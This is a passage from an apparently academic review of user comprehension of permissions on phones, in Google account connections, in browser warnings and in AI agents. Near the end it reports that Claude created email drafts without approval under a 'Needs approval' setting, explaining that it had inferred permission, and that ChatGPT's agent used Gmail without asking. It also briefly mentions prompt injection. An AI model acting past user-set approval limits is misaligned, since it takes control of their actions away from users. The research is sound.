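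The evidence is much less encouraging on whether users know what a request allows than on whether they know it makes sense. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?*, showed 359 Android and iPhone users the real dialogs and asked what an app could do after approval. Only 6.1% answered all four of their questions correctly. About 28% erred only by leaving out things the app could do, while 66% chose at least one thing it couldn't. The 6.1% is higher than the 8 in 302 of a decade earlier, but this doesn't show that understanding improved, because the questions were different and no one gave the same test under both systems.

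Asking for permissions during use confused users in some new ways. The dialogs were shorter than the old list, and each covered a whole group of permissions. Allowing an app to "make and manage phone calls" also gave it the phone's unique ID, which about three quarters of respondents didn't realise. Old apps could still receive all their permissions at installation, and 38% of the Android respondents wrongly thought such an app would ask again later. *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk* (2026), a study of Android's permission groups, uses the term "capability drift" for the gap between what people believe they approved and what an app can do afterwards.

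One change of wording seems to have helped. By the time Shen and colleagues ran their survey, iPhones let users choose whether an app could use their location always or only while the app was in use. Of the iPhone users who answered the location question, 83% understood that "always" included when the app was in the background. In a 2013 study that they cite, only 17% of people knew that apps in the background could have the same abilities as apps on the screen. The samples and questions differed, but the gap is so large that the buttons probably explain part of it, because people who see both options can tell that they differ.

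### How much a stated purpose helps

*Explanation Beats Context* (Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues, 2021) separated the effect of when an app asks for permission from the effect of giving a reason. The researchers built 30 mock apps, each in four versions, and had 473 people try them. The versions asked either at launch or in context, when the app needed the data, and either with or without a sentence explaining why. People approved 74% of requests made at launch without a reason and 92% of those made in context with one. People also rated how clearly they understood a request's purpose. Adding a reason at launch raised those ratings more than twice as much as asking in context did. When the app gave a reason, timing made almost no difference to the ratings.

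These ratings measure how informed people felt. When the researchers asked participants to recall the explanation they had seen, only 49% of the answers were right. The main effects held among people who remembered at least one explanation, so inattention doesn't account for them. Still, with about half the answers wrong, the explanations can't have done much for lasting comprehension.

The reliability of a stated purpose also depends on who writes it, and on phones that is the app's developer. In *SCOPE*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested 600 popular Chinese apps and compared 873 explanations with what the apps did. They found that 28% of the explanations were incomplete, mostly because they didn't mention advertising or analytics code from other companies. For example, a navigation app said it used location for route planning and finding nearby vehicles, but an advertising component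 in the app also read the location. The researchers spent as little as five minutes on an app, so the true share is probably higher.

Many users don't know enough to allow for this. Shen and colleagues found that 55% of iPhone users didn't know that developers write the explanations in permission dialogs, and most of these people thought the text came from the system. Explanations also seem to make people more likely to approve requests. In the study by Cao and colleagues, participants refused 7.1% of requests that came with an explanation and 15.4% of those that didn't. Some of that difference may arise because better-run apps are more likely to explain their requests. But if people approve more requests because of text that is often incomplete, their decisions could get worse while they feel better informed.

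Few people regularly review their app permissions. Of the 20 people Shen and colleagues interviewed, two did. When the interviewers had participants look at their settings, five quickly noticed a permission they hadn't expected an app to have. *PrivacyAssist* (2026) reports that 19% of a more recent sample regularly checked app permissions and that 42% found the data-safety information in Google's app store unclear.

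### Applying the phone studies to agents

The purpose of a request should matter to users of agents too, and an agent can explain it by referring to the user's task. A permission prompt could say that the assistant is asking to open a folder to find the date of a school trip. The phone experiments suggest that people would like such explanations and approve more requests. They don't show that people would get better at refusing requests the task doesn't need, because neither Lin and colleagues nor Elbitar and colleagues tested whether people would catch false explanations. If the model writes the reason itself after a hidden instruction has misled it, the reason may be convincing but wrong.

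Agent users will probably also be surprised by background access, as Android users were. An agent can work for an hour while its user does something else, and most of its tool calls then resemble the accesses that phones logged with the screen off. Broad labels on consent screens are also likely to make users overestimate what an agent can access, as Android's category headings did for apps.

The interviewee who thought that an app with network access could send text messages was wrong, because Android enforced a separate permission for texting. An agent with a shell or a logged-in browser, however, has nothing like Android's fixed list of permissions. The interviewee's reasoning would often be right about an agent, which may be able to send email through its browser even if it has no mail tool. People who overestimated phone apps by assuming that one kind of access leads to another might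 therefore judge agents fairly well.

A phone app is also a fixed program. Lin and colleagues could analyse the flashlight app once, and the result applied to everyone who had that version. Their screen could then show the next user a warning that 95% of people had been surprised. But two people with the same agent may have connected different accounts and set different rules, so one person's surprise is a weaker guide to what the other should expect.

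An agent's needs depend on its task, so people would have to judge each access against that task, which is harder than seeing that a flashlight app doesn't need their location. Permission to read mail gives them little help, because it doesn't cover what the agent does with what it reads. Ana would be happy for her assistant to read a letter from the school and put the trip in her calendar, but she would object if it copied her son's name and class from the letter into a form on a shop's website.

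## What people know about apps connected to their online accounts

When a user connects an app to a Google account, the developer's server can fetch mail or calendar entries even while the user's phone and laptop are off. Many agents reach mail and cloud storage through such connections. Studies of these connections show how well people keep track of access they approved once and can't see being used.

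### From the consent screen to a lasting connection

Google describes the process in its documentation for developers. For Ana's assistant, it would go roughly like this:

1. Before Ana sees anything, the developer registers the assistant with Google and gets an ID for it.
2. Ana presses "Connect", and the assistant sends her browser to a Google page. The request includes the scopes that the developer has chosen.
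3. Ana signs in. If the developer wants her name, email address and photo, one page asks about those. The next page lists the scopes for her mail and calendars, and she approves or refuses.
4. Google sends back a code, which the developer's server exchanges for an access token and a refresh token. The server also gets a list of the scopes that Ana approved.
5. The server stores the refresh token and keeps renewing its access without showing Ana anything.

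The page carries Google's name, but the developer decides what to ask for. Ana may be able to accept only part of the request. According to Google's *How to handle granular permissions*, if an app requests two or more scopes beyond basic identity details, the page shows a checkbox for each, so she could share her calendars and withhold her mail. If the app requests one such scope and nothing else, she can only approve or deny it. In either case, she can't grant just part of a scope.

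After Ana closes the page, the app's access usually has no end date. Li, Tian and Jin (2026) report in *OAuthHub* that most account providers end an app's access only if the app hasn't used it for six months, and that a few never end it. Because the app's own activity counts as use, an assistant that checks Ana's mail every morning could keep its access for years after she stopped reading its summaries.

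WorkOS, which sells login software to developers, lists other events that stop a Google refresh token from working, such as the user revoking access or a time limit on the access running out. Changing the account password also stops the token, but only if the token covers Gmail. If the assistant held separate tokens for mail and calendars, a new password would disconnect the mail but not the calendars.

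Thieves can also use long-lived tokens. After attackers breached Vercel, a web hosting company, a security executive told IT Brief New Zealand that an employee had given an AI app broad access to a work Google account. The executive said that whoever stole the app's token didn't need the employee's login details.

### What people remembered about their own accounts

Balash, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts*, compared what people remembered about apps connected to their Google accounts with the actual connections. In the first of two online surveys, they showed 432 people a sample consent screen with a short explanation and asked whether they remembered ever giving an outside app access to their Google account; 52% did. For the second survey, 214 of these people installed a browser extension that read Google's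 list of the apps with access to their account, and they spent a minute looking through the list.

The extension found outside apps on 143 of the 214 accounts, not counting services that people only signed in to with Google. Those 143 people had an average of six apps each, although the median was three and one person had 49. The apps had had access for 285 days on average, and one had had it for almost seven years.

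Many people didn't know about these connections. In the first survey, 95 of the returning participants had answered "no" or "unsure" when asked if they remembered granting access, but 52 of them had at least one app connected. The researchers then asked each participant with connected apps about up to three of those apps: the newest, the oldest and one picked at random. A third couldn't remember authorising at least one of these apps, and 49% hadn't been aware that at least one had permission to use their account data. The rates for any single app were lower. For example, 35% hadn't been aware that their newest app had this permission.

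People remembered authorising their newest app no more often than their oldest (74% against 81%, a difference that could be due to chance), so fading memory doesn't explain these results very well. People still used some of the oldest apps every week, which would have kept them in mind. But many participants probably never formed much of a memory of authorising the app. One wrote of the consent screen, "It was a pop up so I didn't consider it much at all." A few assumed that Google had vetted the app or partnered with its developer.

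Several participants had deleted an app from their phone and were surprised to find it still on Google's list, so they had clearly underestimated its access.

Balash and colleagues asked participants how confident they were that they understood each permission, but didn't test whether they understood what each app could do. For the six most common permissions, more than half were confident or very confident. Participants answered the questions about awareness after seeing the list, and Balash and colleagues warn that some may have overstated what they remembered. The true rate of forgetting could therefore be higher than reported.

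### What they wanted to change

Before the study, 80% of the people with connected apps had rarely or never reviewed them. After seeing the list, 43% of this group wanted to remove at least one app, and 52% wanted to change which parts of their account at least one app could access. Google's page let them remove apps but not change individual permissions, but 27 participants still named permissions they would change, such as Dropbox's access to their contacts.

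Whether people wanted to remove an app depended mostly on whether they used it. The odds of wanting to remove it were about six times lower if they had used it in the past month, and about six times lower if they thought its access benefited them. Neither the number of permissions an app held nor how concerned people were about it made a clear difference. People who wanted to change what an app could access were also much more likely to want to remove it, perhaps because removing it was the only change they could make.

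Participants worried least about some of the broadest permissions. Of the six most common permissions, the vaguely worded "See your personal info" concerned them most, and permission to change their Google calendar concerned them least. They rated permission to read, send and delete their Gmail as the most necessary. Balash and colleagues suggest that people extended their trust in Google to the apps. A simpler explanation is that an email program obviously needs access to email, while participants couldn't tell what "personal info" included. People may react the same way when an agent requests access to their mailbox, because that request also seems to fit the product's purpose.

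When asked about possible new features, 89% of the 214 participants wanted to be able to mark particular emails, contacts or events as off limits to outside apps, and 53% wanted apps to ask for approval every time they accessed the account. They might have changed their minds after experiencing the requests, given how often phone apps use their permissions. Most (59%) also favoured having to reapprove their apps once a year. These are stated wishes, and the researchers didn't check later whether anyone had removed an app.

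### People can understand a scope when they read it

The *OAuthHub* study gives a much better impression of what users understand. Li, Tian and Jin built OAuthHub to reduce the data that connected apps receive. The program runs on the user's phone or computer and holds the account's access token. Each app declares which data it needs and when, and OAuthHub fetches the data and passes on only what the app declared. For example, Uber can look for flight bookings in a customer's email, but it has to request access to every message because Gmail has no permission that covers only travel bookings. OAuthHub would find the relevant messages and send Uber only the flight dates and times.

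Apps connected to online accounts often request more access than they need. Li, Tian and Jin examined 62 apps that connect to Google accounts and judged, mainly from the apps' descriptions, that 50 did so.

To see how users would respond to narrower requests, the researchers recruited 100 US residents online and excluded four who failed an attention check. Each participant considered three connections: Zoom to Google Calendar, Uber to Gmail, and the note-taking app Notability to Google Drive. For each connection, the survey randomly showed either the conventional Google consent screen or OAuthHub's.

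The first question about Zoom was what data the app would be able to access if respondents granted the permission. The four options were events they explicitly shared with others, all their calendar events, all Zoom meeting events, and the topics, times and links of Zoom meetings. The next question was "How likely would you grant the app the requested permission?", with five possible answers from "extremely unlikely" to "extremely likely".

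| Connection | Understood the conventional request | Understood the OAuthHub request | Relative fall in refusals with OAuthHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom to Google Calendar | 97% | 97% | 72% |
| Uber to Gmail | 94% | 87% | 56% |
| Notability to Google Drive | 91% | 96% | 78% |

For each of the three apps, over 40% of the people who saw a conventional request refused it, meaning they said they were somewhat or extremely unlikely to grant it. For Zoom, 42.5% refused with the conventional screen and 12% with OAuthHub's. Nobody saw both screens for the same app, so the 40% isn't the share who preferred the narrower version. With about 48 people per screen, the drop of 30 percentage points for Zoom has a margin of error of roughly 17 points either way.

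The comprehension test was easy because participants answered only one question per app, right after a screen that contained the answer. The questions covered which data the app could see, but not whether Zoom could delete events (it could) or how long access would last. Phone users did far worse when Shen and colleagues asked them to identify everything an app could do after approval. People who know that Zoom can see their whole calendar may still be wrong about what else it can do there.

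The fall in refusals is also hard to attribute to narrower access alone. OAuthHub's screen told people that their own device would process the data and let them preview what the app would receive, and either feature could have reassured them. However, many of those who objected to the conventional requests said the access was excessive. One participant would have given Uber access to a folder of travel emails, but not to the whole mailbox.

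### Why good comprehension and poor awareness can coexist

The two studies tested people at different times. Li, Tian and Jin had participants answer questions immediately after reading a consent screen, while Balash and colleagues asked about screens that most participants had last seen months earlier, while trying to do something else. Ana could easily do well in the first study and badly in the second. When she connects the assistant, she can say that it will be able to read all her mail, but by the following spring she may have forgotten that it is connected.

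Understanding a request may also make little difference to whether people agree to it if the only alternative is to give up the app. In *OAuthHub*, many people said they would refuse, but saying so didn't lose them anything. *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which people took a quiz on a privacy policy. In the groups that could agree to the policy whatever their score, 96.9% of those who understood it well enough to pass agreed, as did 97.3% of those who didn't. Privacy policies differ from consent screens, but people often have to accept or reject either one as a whole.

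When Balash and colleagues ran their surveys, most Google users had to grant an app every permission it requested or none. Google had proposed separate permissions in 2018, but in September 2021 Dropbox, Zoom and the most popular apps in Google's marketplace for work software still used all-or-nothing screens. Checkboxes for individual permissions have since become more common. Google required them in one class of new add-ons to its office software from May 2025 and gave existing add-ons until December (Google, 2025).

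A reminder can help people who have forgotten a connection, but people who knowingly accepted too broad a scope need a narrower one.

### One scope for every later task

Agents make both problems harder. Uber's request is broad, but the feature behind it does one thing, so a customer can guess how Uber will use the access. People often connect an agent for one task, and the same scope then covers every later task. According to Notebookcheck, ChatGPT requests a Gmail scope that lets it read, write and send mail. Someone who connects it to find the date of a school trip has also given it the access it would need to reply to the school a month later, with no new consent screen from Google. The assistant may have its own controls on when it uses this access, but these settings don't change what the account provider has granted, according to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*.

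An agent can also start work without a new request from the user. OpenAI's *Google app for ChatGPT data controls FAQ* describes tasks that respond to new Gmail messages until the user pauses or deletes the task. The user can limit a task to messages from a certain sender or with a certain subject, but the scope it relies on is not limited to those messages.

Periodic reminders would probably lead people to remove agents they no longer use. They would do less about an agent in daily use, because recent use and perceived benefit most inclined participants in the Google study to keep an app. Someone who relies on an assistant every day needs a way to narrow its access without removing it.

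A few narrower scopes already exist. One Gmail scope lets an add-on view messages only when the user interacts with the add-on, and a Google Calendar scope shows only when a person is free or busy. Google also advises developers to request a scope only when a feature needs it, for example when the user presses an "Add to Calendar" button. This would make the reason for the request clearer, but once an agent has the scope, it can keep using it for other things.

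OAuthHub-style filtering could narrow access much further. Li, Tian and Jin reviewed 218 apps and found only six that their system couldn't support, because those apps needed data when the user's device might be off. But developers must declare in advance what an app will need, and the developer of a general assistant can't know whether Ana will ask about school letters or a refund. Each task would need a new filter, so Ana would either face more requests or have to trust the model to set the filters itself. The design also assumes that the user's device is trustworthy, which is less certain when an agent runs there with an unrestricted shell.

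Ana could get some of the benefit now with a second email account. She could set Gmail to forward bills and letters from the school to that account, and connect the assistant only to it. The scope would still be "all your email", but the mailbox would contain only what she wanted the assistant to read.

No study yet seems to have examined what people understand from an AI assistant's account consent screen or what they remember about it later. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) comes fairly close, but its 16 participants tried a way of authorising calls to tool servers. Wu and colleagues asked people to imagine training a personal assistant of the future and to decide what data it could use. They first asked about privacy concerns, which may have made participants more cautious than they would be when connecting a real account. A browser extension like the one in the Google study could help fill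 this gap. Researchers could ask agent users which accounts they had connected and what the agent could do in each, then compare the answers with the scopes on Google's list.

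## How repetition and wording change responses to browser warnings

Studies of browser warnings are a good source on how repetition, wording and layout affect behaviour. A browser may show the same person the same warning many times, whereas an account consent screen usually appears once, when someone connects an app. Browser makers can also record how people respond to real warnings.

Much of the research concerns certificate warnings, which many papers call SSL warnings. When a browser opens a secure website, it checks a certificate meant to prove that the site is genuine. If the check fails, an attacker on the network may be impersonating the site to read or change what the user sends and receives. But the cause may also be a mistake in the site's setup, and the browser usually can't distinguish the two. It shows a warning, and the user can leave or click through to the site. The click-through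 rate is the share of warnings that people click through.

People may click through a warning because they haven't taken it in, because they misunderstand it, or because they think it is a false alarm. A more noticeable warning would mainly help with inattention, and a clearer one with misunderstanding. If people are right that most warnings are false alarms, the browser should probably show fewer of them. A click-through rate doesn't show which of these problems a warning has.

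### What people do with real warnings

In *Crying Wolf*, a laboratory study by Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues (2009), 100 people saw certificate warnings while looking up information online. According to *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013), 90% of participants using Internet Explorer 7 and 55% of those using Firefox 3 clicked through the warning to reach their bank's website. The rates for a university library's website were 100% and 60%, so people were only slightly more careful with their bank. But when other researchers repeated the study, over 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

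Akhawe and Felt avoided this problem in 2013 by using data that Firefox and Chrome collected from some of their users, covering responses to more than 25 million real warnings. The study also included warnings about malware (malicious software) and phishing.

| Click-through rate | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware warnings | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing warnings | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate warnings | 33.0% | 70.2% |

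In both browsers, people clicked through certificate warnings far more often than malware or phishing warnings, as you would expect if they had learned which warnings to believe. The malware and phishing warnings came from a list of dangerous sites with very few errors, whereas an earlier study had found that 20% of the thousand most popular secure sites set off false certificate warnings. But the warnings also looked different, so people's judgements about false alarms may not be the only reason for the gap.

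Chrome's 70.2% click-through rate also overstates how much more careless its users were than Firefox users. Firefox could remember a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome showed the warning on every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of someone who leaves one site after a warning but visits another nine times. That person would have a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Chrome also didn't let users click through the warning on some important sites, such as PayPal, where people would probably have been more cautious. The blocked sites could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points between the browsers.

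Chrome users were quickest to dismiss the warning they saw most. Over half of the certificate warnings were about an issuer that the browser didn't trust. People clicked through 82% of these, and about half of those clicks came within 1.7 seconds. They clicked through 57% of the much rarer warnings about expired certificates, and about half of those clicks came within 2.7 seconds. Akhawe and Felt attribute this to fatigue. But a site with an untrusted certificate produces the same warning on every visit, and a regular visitor who recognises it can sensibly dismiss it in a second. The timings can't distinguish these visitors from people who never read the warning.

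### How repetition reduces attention

Habituation, which Android's designers feared, is a decline in attention to repeated messages. According to *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018), the brain stores a template of what it has seen and unconsciously compares new sights with that template. When a sight matches, the person relies on the template and responds less. Changing the warning's appearance or not showing it for a while restores some of the response.

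Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, ran an experiment that comes close to isolating the effect of inattention. They paid people to dismiss as many copies of a dialog box as they could in five minutes. At first, one line in the box showed how many dialogs they had dismissed. Halfway through, that line changed to an instruction to press "No" to finish early. The instruction was easy to understand and people had a good reason to follow it, but only 14% of those who saw the ordinary dialog followed it the first time it appeared.

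Other groups saw designs that delayed the "Yes" button or made people do something with the important line before they could press it. In each of these groups, between 43% and 73% of people responded at once, with the highest rate among those who had to retype the line. Some of them may have tried "No" because the design annoyed them. Printing the line in yellow on black hardly helped, with 15% responding at once. *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), a follow-up by the same researchers, varied how often the dialog appeared. Vance and colleagues report that more frequent exposure cut the share of people who noticed a change at once to about a third.

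Brain imaging suggests that attention to a repeated warning starts to decline very early. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, found a large drop in activity in visual processing areas the second time people saw a warning. Activity fell less for "polymorphic" warnings, which change their appearance. *From Warning to Wallpaper* describes a similar result from brain scans of 25 people, and from a test of 80 people on their own computers that used mouse movements as an indirect measure of attention.

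Vance and colleagues then followed 15 people for longer, scanning them on five consecutive days while tracking their eyes. Each day, the participants saw 40 warnings four times each. Half always looked the same, and the other half changed colour, gained a symbol, or jiggled or grew as they appeared. Attention fell within each day and only partly recovered overnight. Attention to the changing warnings fell more slowly. However, participants saw 260 images a day in a scanner and didn't have to decide whether to obey any of the warnings.

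The same team ran a three-week field experiment on students' decisions about whether to install apps. Each weekday, the team asked 102 students to install and rank three Android apps from an app store that seemed unconnected to the researchers. The store listed each app's permissions before installation. The team told students to reject any app that could charge their credit card, delete their photos, record from the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data. Students had to pass a quiz on these four permissions before starting. They saw about five permission warnings a day.

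At the start, students rejected 87% of the apps with a forbidden permission. After three weeks, those who always saw the same warning design rejected 55%, while those whose warnings changed appearance rejected 76%.

Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the decline. The students had passed the quiz, and at the end they still rated the forbidden permissions as far more worrying than the others (6.0 against 2.0 on a seven-point scale). They may have started to see the warnings as false alarms, since nothing bad happened when they installed a forbidden app. But that was true of both groups, so the 21-point difference between them is better evidence that attention had faded. Changing the design didn't fully stop the decline, and three weeks is too short to show whether people eventually get used to the changes too.

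People can also pay less attention to a warning because it resembles other messages they see often. *The Fog of Warnings* describes three experiments in which people who had become habituated to ordinary notifications also responded less to security warnings. The effect was smaller when the warnings looked different from the notifications or required a different action. Users could similarly overlook an agent's rare request to send a file if it appears in the same box as a hundred requests to read one. Most Chrome users saw no more than one certificate warning a month, whereas a coding agent can ask for approval many times in an hour.

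### Making people look at the important detail

Bravo-Lillo and colleagues ran two further experiments to test whether forcing people to pay attention leads to better decisions. Participants believed they were evaluating online games, but the last game's website secretly belonged to the researchers. In one experiment, a dialog asked 2,277 people to install software from either "Microsoft Corporation" or "Miicr0s0ft Corporation". With the ordinary dialog, 63% installed the genuine software and 61% the suspicious one, so the publisher's name made almost no difference. Another version moved a yellow highlight to the name and disabled the install button for five seconds. In that version, 60% still installed the genuine software, but only 31% installed the suspicious one.

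A follow-up question about the publisher's name helped show whether people had overlooked it or chosen to ignore it. Of the 53 people who installed the suspicious software from the ordinary dialog, 44 couldn't pick out the misspelled name. When the dialog used the highlight and delay, 30 people installed the software, and only 14 of them couldn't identify the name. The other 16 had apparently noticed it and gone ahead anyway. In pilot tests, people who did this often said their antivirus software would protect them.

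The other experiment is closer to an agent's permission prompt. The game asked for access either to a website cookie, which is harmless, or to all files and folders on the computer. This table gives the results for six of the seven designs.

| Design | Approved the cookie | Approved all files | Approved all files and couldn't identify the request afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dialog | 57% | 51% | 42% |
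| Yellow on black | 62% | 38% | 27% |
| Highlight, 5-second delay | 36% | 27% | 19% |
| Highlight, 10-second delay | 24% | 19% | 8% |
| Highlight, then swipe across the text | 49% | 30% | 12% |
| Retype the text | 23% | 7% | 0% |

Of the 41 people who gave a game access to all their files through the ordinary dialog, 34 couldn't say minutes later what they had approved. If the program had been real, most of them would probably have underestimated its access.

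The ten-second delay reduced approvals of access to all files from 51% to 19%, but it reduced approvals of the harmless request almost as much. People became less willing to approve requests without getting better at telling them apart. The differences between the special designs are uncertain because the groups that saw them had only about 30 to 40 people for each request. Only retyping produced a statistically significant improvement over the ordinary dialog, and only when the researchers excluded people who knew what they were approving.

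Forcing attention also slows people down. In the five-minute experiment, people took a median of 37 seconds to complete their first swipe. With practice this fell below five seconds, which was still three or four seconds slower than an ordinary dialog. Someone who answered 100 prompts a day would lose about six minutes. The delay may be reasonable for a few serious requests, but people would probably resent it for routine ones.

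### Safer choices without better understanding

Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues (2014), in *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*, put a near-exact copy of Firefox's certificate warning into Chrome to compare the two designs within one browser. The share of people who clicked through the warning fell from 67.9% to 56.1%. The researchers estimated that the design of Firefox's warning, including a further dialog that they didn't copy, explained between a third and a half of the difference in click-through rates between the browsers. Adding a drawing of a policeman didn't lower the click-through rate, and requiring a simple second step had little effect, since 98% of people who took the first step towards the site also completed the second.

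In the next attempt, described in *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), Felt, Ainslie and colleagues also tried to improve understanding. They cite earlier evidence that people misread certificate warnings. In a survey by Sunshine and colleagues, for example, one respondent thought that using a Mac would prevent any harm, which might be reasonable for malware but not for an attack on the network. The new text was short and avoided technical terms. Its heading was "Your connection is not private", and it warned that attackers might be trying to steal information such as passwords, messages or credit cards.

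The researchers showed online survey respondents either this text or the text from another browser warning, in the same plain layout. They collected 7,537 answers, each to a single question about the warning. One question asked respondents to choose whether ignoring the warning while checking email might give the computer malware or might let a hacker read the email. The share who correctly chose the hacker rose from 38% with Chrome's old text to 49% with the new one, about the share expected from guessing.

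Participants also answered a question about what a hacker might see if someone ignored the warning on a bank's website. Only 18% chose bank statements alone, the same as with the old text. Most (65%) overestimated the attacker's access, thinking that everything on the list was at risk, including documents on their own computer.

In a month-long experiment with users of pre-release versions of Chrome, the researchers separated the effect of the new text from that of a new layout. The layout had a bright blue button for leaving and hid the link to the site behind the word "Advanced".

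| Text | Layout | Share of warnings that people heeded |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New | 58.3% |

The new text alone made a difference of 1.2 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Adding the new layout made a difference of 26 points. When Google released the new warning to everyone, the share of warnings that people heeded rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% about four months later, so novelty probably doesn't explain the change.

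The Chrome study suggests that a design can make people safer without teaching them anything. It doesn't quite prove this, because the survey tested only the text, and people may have learned from the new layout that Chrome advised against continuing. They could hardly have learned from it who the attacker was or which data was at risk, though, because it contained no information about either.

The permission experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues provides more direct evidence because it recorded both people's decisions and what they knew about the request. Of the 28 people who would have had to retype the game's request for all their files, 26 refused. But their answers imply that 15 of those 26 couldn't identify what the game had requested, and they may have refused just to avoid the typing. Their refusals are therefore poor evidence that they understood the request.

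It is less certain that Chrome's users became safer. Felt and colleagues didn't know which warnings came from real attacks, so they couldn't tell whether people were avoiding attacks or mostly staying away from harmless sites. They also worried that some people might overlook the "Advanced" link and think they couldn't continue to the site, although they found no complaints about this in Chrome's help centre. Encouraging caution is still sensible when users can't tell a real attack from a false alarm and leaving a site is only a small inconvenience.

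An agent's maker could use the same methods, for example by highlighting "Deny" and putting "Allow" behind another click. This might well stop some harmful actions, but it would protect users only when a prompt appeared, and it would give Ana no reason to move her passport scans off the laptop.

### When it makes sense to approve almost everything

Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2011) observe in *Bridging the Gap in Computer Security Warnings* that even experts dismiss warnings they understand because they consider the warnings unimportant. Certificate warnings often are unimportant. In the talk *Improving SSL warnings*, Felt listed harmless causes such as a computer clock set to the wrong time, the login page of a Wi-Fi network and antivirus software. Akhawe and Felt accept that clicking through false warnings "may be safe and rational".

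The argument depends on the base rate, the share of all requests that are harmful. Suppose Ana's assistant asks her to approve 1,000 actions in a year, 2 of which would do harm. At 30 seconds each, reading the requests properly would take her more than 8 hours. If each harmful action took an hour to put right, she could approve everything and spend only 2 hours fixing the damage, so she would be better off not reading the requests.

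She could save time by refusing anything that looks suspicious at a glance. If this caught 90% of harmful requests but also stopped 5% of harmless ones, she would refuse an average of 1.8 harmful requests and about 50 harmless ones. Over 96% of her refusals would be mistakes, and each might interrupt a task she wanted done. She would soon have good reason to distrust her suspicions.

More generally, reading a request is worthwhile when

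p × q × L > t

where p is the chance that the request is harmful, q is the chance that reading it would reveal the harm, L is the loss if the action goes ahead and t is the cost of reading it. With Ana's figures, and assuming that reading always reveals the harm, L must be more than about 4 hours. If reading reveals it only half the time, L must be more than about 8 hours.

The argument for approving everything therefore fails when a rare harm is large. If one of the two harmful actions sent Ana's passport scans to a thief and took 100 hours of her time, she would lose 101 hours by approving everything, compared with about 8 by reading every request.

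Users may not learn from experience soon enough that some requests are harmful. If each request has a 0.2% chance of being harmful, a user who approves 300 requests has a 55% chance of never having approved a harmful one. Some harm also stays hidden, so even a user who has approved a harmful request may still believe that every request was safe.

People can also misjudge which warnings are false alarms. A certificate warning on a well-run site is more likely to mean an attack, because such a site is less likely to have a faulty certificate. But according to Felt and colleagues, six of the non-expert interviewees in *Bridging the Gap* thought it was fine to ignore certificate warnings on bank websites because banks have good security.

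A mistaken belief about an agent's access can similarly distort the estimate of L. If Ana thinks a shell command can reach only the Household folder, she will assume the worst outcome is a lost bill, and quick approval will seem reasonable. If only 50 of the 1,000 requests could send mail or open files outside that folder, and she knew which ones, she could read those carefully in 25 minutes and approve the rest at a glance.

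## What the permission settings of current agents say and do

If Ana wants to read only the 50 requests that could do serious damage, the assistant's prompts and settings have to identify them. Android enforced the permissions it listed, and Google's consent screens describe real scopes, so studies of phones and online accounts could mostly treat a wrong answer about access as the user's mistake. But an agent's settings may not match what the agent does, and then even a user who reads them carefully will be wrong.

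### Five agents under their own settings

In late May and early June 2026, Michael and Roesner compared the permission settings of five commercial agents with how the agents behaved. They tested two from Anthropic, the Claude chatbot and Claude Cowork, which works with the user's files and apps. The other three were OpenAI's ChatGPT in chat mode, ChatGPT in agent mode (where the model operates a remote browser) and the coding agent Codex.

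For each agent, the researchers started with a new account in a clean environment and searched the menus for permission settings. They granted a few permissions, such as access to one folder or to a Gmail account they had created for the study. They then asked the agent to do things those permissions should allow, including drafting and sending an email, and repeated the requests in a fresh session under each setting. Finally, they withdrew the permissions and checked whether the agent had lost access.

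| Agent | What the user could choose | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each tool | Under "Needs approval", it sometimes created an email draft without asking |
| Claude Cowork | Whether to grant access to a folder | Old tasks kept the access, and the app had no way to withdraw it |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Whether to approve each action | It asked every time, and users couldn't approve anything in advance |
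| ChatGPT, agent mode | Nothing, for the remote browser | It used Gmail without asking |
| Codex | Whether to approve actions or turn on automated review | Review was off by default and, once on, covered every tool in the session |

When Claude created the draft, the tool call was marked in the browser's log as needing no approval. The researchers asked why, and Claude answered that it had inferred permission from their request. They got the same result at least three times in June and July, and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. Users could prevent it only by removing Claude's access to the tool entirely.

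Many users wouldn't have minded, since a draft does little harm and the researchers had asked for one. The example also doesn't show that Claude would have sent an email without asking. But the label "Needs approval" doesn't specify whose approval, and most people who saw it next to "Always allow" and "Blocked" would probably take it to mean their own. Someone who chose it to see every action before it happened would have underestimated what Claude could do on its own.

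When Cowork asked for permission to delete files in a folder, its warning wrongly implied that the permission would end when the user started a new task. New tasks did start without the permission, but the old task stayed in the app's history and still had the permission when the researchers reopened it. As far as they could tell, a user could permanently withdraw the permission only through the operating system, where that was possible, or by uninstalling the app. Most of the commercial agents let users change permissions later, but only 6 of the 21 research designs in the same review clearly did.

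ChatGPT's agent mode had no permission settings for its browser, so it had no misleading label. But a user who knew from chat mode that ChatGPT asks before using Gmail could easily expect the same in agent mode. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports, based on public documents, that ChatGPT's agent requires approval for sensitive steps such as paying at a checkout. Both accounts can be true if the agent asks before making a purchase but not before opening a mailbox. A user would then need to know which steps OpenAI considers sensitive.

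In one test, ChatGPT could do less than its settings allowed. The user asked it to send an email whose text imitated a prompt injection, and it refused, citing OpenAI's safety checks.

The walkthrough shows that these mismatches existed, but not how often they occurred. Michael and Roesner tried only a few permissions, and they couldn't inspect the internal rules of any of the five products.

### What has changed since the walkthrough

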